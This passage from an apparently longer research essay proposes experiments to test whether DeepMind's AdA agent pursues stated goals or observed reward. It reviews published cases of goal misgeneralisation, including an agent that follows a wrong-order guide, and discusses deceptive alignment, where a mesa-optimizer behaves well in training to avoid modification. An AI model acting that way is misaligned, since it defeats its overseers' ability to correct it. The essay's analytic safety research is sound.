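The experiment needs two controls. In one, the reward follows the stated goal as usual, which shows whether AdA can do the task in that room. In the other, there is no reward. If AdA drops the cube there too, it may have dropped it in the main test because the reward was missing, not because it was moving towards the rewarded object.

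| What AdA does in trials 2 to 6 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Holds the cube throughout | The stated goal decides, whatever the reward |
| Holds the sphere from the start | Observed reward decides, or AdA repeats what it saw before a reward |
| Starts with the cube, then changes to the sphere | AdA begins with the stated goal and corrects it from feedback |
| Holds neither for long | The conflict disrupts AdA, and the test says little about its goals |

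The result in the second row has two possible explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers could stop rewarding AdA for holding the sphere halfway through and start rewarding it for holding a third object that it hasn't yet held. An agent that repeats past successes would keep holding the sphere, while one that looks for reward would start exploring again. None of these results would show that AdA searches internally. To show that, researchers would have to find where the network represents the target object, change that representation, and check whether AdA makes a sensible plan for the new target.

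It isn't obvious which result would be better. AdA's base objective is reward, so by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an agent that pursued the stated goal instead of reward would be misaligned with its training. Yet a person who told AdA to fetch a black cube would probably prefer that agent. The designers didn't have to choose between reward and the stated goal during training.

### Following a bad guide

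The closest published experiment involves another DeepMind agent that receives its own past reward as an input. It must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the next correct sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, the agent sometimes has a partner that knows the order, and the partner can disappear partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone. Shah and colleagues report that it usually gets the order right on the first try.

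They then replaced the partner with one that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, collected repeated negative rewards and performed far worse than an agent that acts at random. A sensible agent would have noticed the penalty, left the partner and worked out the order by experiment. The designers had specified the reward correctly, and the agent's input showed its mistake at every step. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it even repeats a wrong path from memory after the demonstrator has gone.

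In training, partners were always right, so following them led to reward, just as pursuing the stated goal does for AdA. But AdA spends much of its training alone on tasks where first attempts fail, so it has far more practice at changing course when it gets no reward. That gives some reason to expect it to handle a bad demonstration better. The demonstrators in AdA's tests were all skilled, so it would be useful to test AdA with a misleading first trial.

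*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar failure in an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was usually at the end of the level, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues found that adding more varied situations to the training prevented this failure. More varied partners are also a proposed fix for the agent that follows bad guides. But it is hard to know in advance which kind of variety matters. XLand's billions of tasks vary in terrain, objects and rules, but not in the link between goal and reward.

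Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples don't show how common it is. The agent with the bad guide is more informative because nobody designed it to fail this way.

### The black cube on the left

AdA shows a milder bias in two of the probe tasks. "Object permanence: yellow cube" and "Object permanence: black cube" use the same world, with no production rules. The player can see the goal cube from the start but loses sight of it before reaching a fork, where the yellow cube is to the right and the black one to the left. With few trials, AdA scores lower when the goal is the yellow cube. In an example recording of the yellow cube task, it goes to the black cube, a dead end. After a demonstration by a fine-tuned agent or a human expert, it goes to the yellow cube in the next trial.

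Bauer and colleagues suggest that AdA acquired a preference during training either for black cubes or for objects on its left. The two tasks can't show which, because the black cube is on the left in both. Repeating them with the cubes swapped would. If AdA then did worse when the goal was the black cube, the bias would be towards the left, and if it still did worse with the yellow one, the bias would be towards black cubes. The generator draws goals uniformly, so a preference for black cubes would have to come from the curriculum's choice of tasks or from chance early in training.

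A third explanation is that AdA has the right goal but forgets where it saw the cube and goes in a default direction. Its success with the black cube would then be luck. Keeping the cubes visible at the fork would test this, since an agent that only forgets would choose correctly if it could still see them.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains that better prediction helps an agent that fails because it predicts the world badly, but can make an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. A longer memory would fix AdA's error if forgetting caused it, but wouldn't necessarily change a preference for black cubes.

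AdA's bias is weak evidence of a wrong goal, because one demonstration removes it and AdA seems to need correction mainly when it has few trials. The bias looks more like a first guess that evidence can override. By contrast, the agent with the bad guide didn't change its behavior, even though it received evidence at every wrong sphere.

### Testing an agent that changes during the test

Whatever its inner loop turns out to be, AdA can behave very differently in the thirteenth trial than in the first, although its weights are the same. A one-trial test will miss anything AdA does after a success or failure in an earlier trial. In the recorded episode of "Wrong pair disappears", AdA failed the first trial and solved the task in the second, so a test that stopped after one trial would have rated it as unable to do the task.

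The opposite error is also possible, as a small experiment by Shah and colleagues shows. In a grid world, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The team trained one agent in 25-step episodes and tested it for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is useful. Later the agent has often destroyed them all, which makes shields worthless, but this agent kept collecting them and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. The environment had changed only through the agent's own actions. An agent trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained in 200-step episodes.

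Hubinger and colleagues note that deployment can differ from training in subtle ways, such as when a system runs for longer or has more memories than it did in training. Both apply to AdA in a 13-trial episode, because it trained on at most six trials. If the trials are long, its early failures also drop out of memory, so it might repeat one of them late in the episode. A test of two or three trials wouldn't reveal this.

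Testers of an agent like this need to know both its weights and what is in its memory. They can run episodes at least as long as those in actual use and record every trial, since the last-trial score doesn't reflect damage done in earlier trials. They can also start episodes with different memories, including misleading ones. Clearing the memory between tasks returns the agent to a state they have tested, but the agent loses everything it has learned from those tasks.

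Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, a harder case in which a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training only so that it won't be modified. They think this requires the mesa-optimizer to have an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, to have some model of the training process, and to expect the threat of modification to end. AdA's design gives little support to any of these conditions. Training clears its memory between episodes and discounts reward steeply, and its inputs contain nothing about the training process. A language-model agent with a lasting memory and access to text about AI training would be a more plausible candidate for deceptive alignment.

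### Reward against prediction

Training on reward may produce a more goal-directed learner than training on prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that maximising reward can lead to agents with unintended goals, either because people specify the reward badly or because the agent learns the wrong goal from a well-specified one. This is plausible because reward training strengthens any behaviour that leads to a rewarded outcome, however the agent gets there, whereas prediction training strengthens whatever matches the next item in the data.

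The bandit test with reversed levers provides some evidence, since the reward-trained RL² failed it and the prediction-trained Algorithm Distillation passed. RL² apparently had a preference that feedback couldn't override, but this may have been a strong habit rather than a goal.

However, training on prediction can also produce goal-directed behaviour, because the network learns to copy whatever produced the data. A network that predicts the actions of a reward-seeking agent will act like one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people might require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. Prediction-trained models can also learn the wrong goal from their context. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables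 and then evaluates an expression. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked a pointless question first, such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

This mistake resembles the reward-trained agents' mistakes, although it happened within a single prompt and involved no reward. Learning the wrong goal is therefore not specific to reinforcement learning. Reward training probably does more to produce behaviour that aims at outcomes, because it is the only one of the two kinds of training that scores them. The size of the difference is uncertain because these examples use different networks, tasks and data. Researchers could measure it by training one network on reward and another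 on recordings of reward-trained agents, using the same family of tasks, and then giving both the test in which the stated goal and the reward disagree.
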